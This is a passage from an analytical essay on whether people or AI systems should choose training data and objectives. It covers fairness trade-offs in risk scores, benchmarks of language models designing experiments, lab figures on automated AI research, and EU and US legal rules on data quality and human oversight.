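By two measures, the software treats the groups equally. In each group, 60% of the people it flags would miss a hearing, and it catches 60% of those who would. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 reliable people in group A, or 40%, and only 80 of the 800 in group B, or 10%. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relation:

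false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here b is the share of the group who would miss a hearing, v is the share of flagged people who would miss one, and m is the share of people who would miss one but aren't flagged, out of all who would. If b differs between groups, then v, m and the false positive rate can't all be the same across groups unless the software makes no false positives or flags nobody who would miss a hearing. More data could reduce all the errors, but as long as some remain, someone has to decide which of these three measures may differ between groups.

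Critics of automation call this a political decision and argue that the people who bear the errors should have a say in it. Their argument holds even if machines choose well. It also counts against many human choosers, since replacing a program with an engineer in the same company would do little to give the people affected a say. Nobody elected the data scientists at CarCorp, and when British police forces lobbied for face recognition software that produced more suspects, they were deciding how many innocent people's faces it would match.

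The argument doesn't rule out software either. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organizations that received the food each helped build a model of their own priorities. For each donation, the models voted on which organization should get it. Software made the individual choices, but the people affected had set the priorities it followed. A legislature could delegate a choice to software in a similar way, as long as it could see the results and take the power back.

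### The case for automation

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for leaving more to machines in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argues that methods built on human knowledge usually help at first, then stop improving, and eventually lose to general methods that can use more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers tried to build in what they knew about the subject but large-scale search or learning did better.

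The lesson suggests that learned filters for training data will outperform hand-written ones. The evidence so far is mixed, since AutoData's recipes beat the human-designed methods but had no lasting advantage over random selection.

Sutton's examples are also limited as evidence about goals, because people had already agreed on the goal in each one. The rules of chess and Go specify what counts as winning, and developers can check a speech recognition system's output against a correct transcript. Computation found better ways to reach those goals. A hospital that can't decide whether to predict cost or illness still has to choose its goal.

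*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) partly addresses whether machines can make these choices. It argues that systems which learn mainly from human text will be limited by what people already know, and that future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. It cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

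They propose taking the rewards from the world as well. If a user asks an agent to improve her fitness, the reward could combine her heart rate, sleep and number of steps. A neural network would choose and combine these signals, and the user's feedback would correct it when the results weren't what she wanted. This automates much of goal specification, including the choice of proxy, but the user still supplies the aim and the correction. She can correct only what she notices, so a plan that raised her step count while slowly injuring her knee could score well for months. Experience doesn't guarantee good coverage either, as KataGo's self-play showed.

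Another argument for automation is that people have blind spots too. People chose medical cost as a measure of need and compiled C4's list of banned words, and the hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias in the cost-based scores. A fair test has to compare a machine's choices with human choices like these.

A person and a program may also do better together if they overlook different things. Suppose each misses 30% of the gaps in a dataset. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the gaps (0.3 × 0.3) will be missed by both. If the program learned what to look for from text by people who share the person's assumptions, that figure could be as high as 30%, and the program would find nothing the person had missed.

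### Models that choose experiments

Choosing training data partly means deciding which experiment to run next, and models have become good at that. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 language models with human experts on eight research tasks, including curating training data and modeling human preferences. The models and experts only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran every experiment, so that the quality of the choices could be measured separately from the ability to write code.

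Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, and assigned at least two to each task. Each expert first spent 4–16 hours reviewing the relevant literature. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure compares how much computation an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what an expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. The comparison favored the experts, since it used the best expert attempt on each task but the average of the model's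 six attempts.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost far less, at $282 on average compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months.

These results contradict the claim that machines necessarily choose experiments worse than people do. They provide much less evidence about whether machines can choose goals, because Jaffe and Sherburn picked the problems and wrote the scoring code. The researchers say they didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

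To test what happens when the goal is less clear, they hid the scoring method and the validation data from two models on four of the tasks, and told the models only that a hidden test existed. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the experiment can't show whether people would have coped better than the models without it.

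Both models responded by building their own test sets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly, a familiar weakness of held-out tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden test. A search can't do this, according to the argument from the unseen, although Opus 5.0 still had to guess what the examiners wanted.

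The models also did less to rule out chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. When results from two datasets differ by a fraction of a percent, as they did in AutoData, a researcher who skips this step can easily choose one because of chance.

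Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none with a component new to the literature, and the experts' submissions contained none either. About 72% of those combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a component. So the lack of new components doesn't distinguish the models from the experts on these tasks.

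InnovationEval tests invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how recent models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. So far the evaluation covers a single technique, which might be unusually hard to find.

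Models also did worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety projects, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. On 92 pairs that the researchers felt strongly about, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. A human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This test is the closest of these to choosing a goal, but it measures agreement with researchers' preferences, so a model that disagreed with them and turned out to be right would lose points.

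### How much work still needs steering

Tests with fixed tasks can fail to measure the work of choosing the tasks, so records from AI companies are a useful check. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work over several rounds or rewrote important parts.

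The label "fully autonomous" still allowed some human direction, since it meant fewer than three rounds of instructions. But the figures show how DeepMind's staff worked, and some of their corrections may have been unnecessary. The figures also include code changes of every kind, so they can't show who chose the training data or the objectives.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic in a late November interview, reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors,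 a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. AI could do much of the work without speeding up the whole process if people or computing power remained the bottleneck, or the situation could have changed in the weeks between the two accounts.

OpenAI's figures are similar in kind. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development.

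The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that machines choose worse than people. When the best models have a clear score and quick feedback, they now choose experiments more efficiently than experts. They do less well when they have to work out what to aim for or which problem deserves the effort. The measured abilities have been improving fast, so this weakness is a poor basis for a permanent rule about what people must do.

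### What the law assigns to people

The European Union's AI Act regulates data gaps almost by name. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the places and circumstances in which the system will be used, to the extent its purpose requires.

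The article also requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to examine where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure, and whether they contain biases that could harm people. The provider must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent it from complying, and work out how to address them. The duty to state what the data are supposed to measure also covers part of how the goal is specified. A company that used medical costs as a measure of need would have to write that assumption down, where a reviewer could question it.

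Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the user generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt from this rule.

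Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

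Article 10 does not require a person to select the data. A provider could have an agent gather examples, search for gaps and write the selection rule, as long as the data met the standard. Article 14 does require people to oversee a system, but only while it is in use, not while it is being trained. If the data fall short, the provider is responsible whether an employee or a program chose them. It can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

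American credit law also places responsibility on a company. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets lenders consider an applicant's age in a credit scoring system only if the system meets certain statistical standards. The lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and must revalidate it periodically. The word "applicants" matters because selective labels leave out the outcomes of people who were refused. The regulation doesn't say whether a person or a program should make the comparison. But a lender that refuses someone must be able to give the specific reasons, and saying that the score was too low isn't enough.

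Lawmakers can go further and reserve some decisions for people. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer's software can assist, but it can't base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. Even this law covers only decisions about individual patients, so an insurer can still automate the choice of training data.

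Making a company responsible for its data limits how it can automate, because it has to know enough about the data to answer for them. The best AutoData recipe would be fairly easy to document, since it is a short program that a person can read. A neural network that scores documents is harder to explain. In either case, reading enough of the selected documents to find rare material is impractical. A reviewer would search them with another program, and would first have to decide what it should look for.
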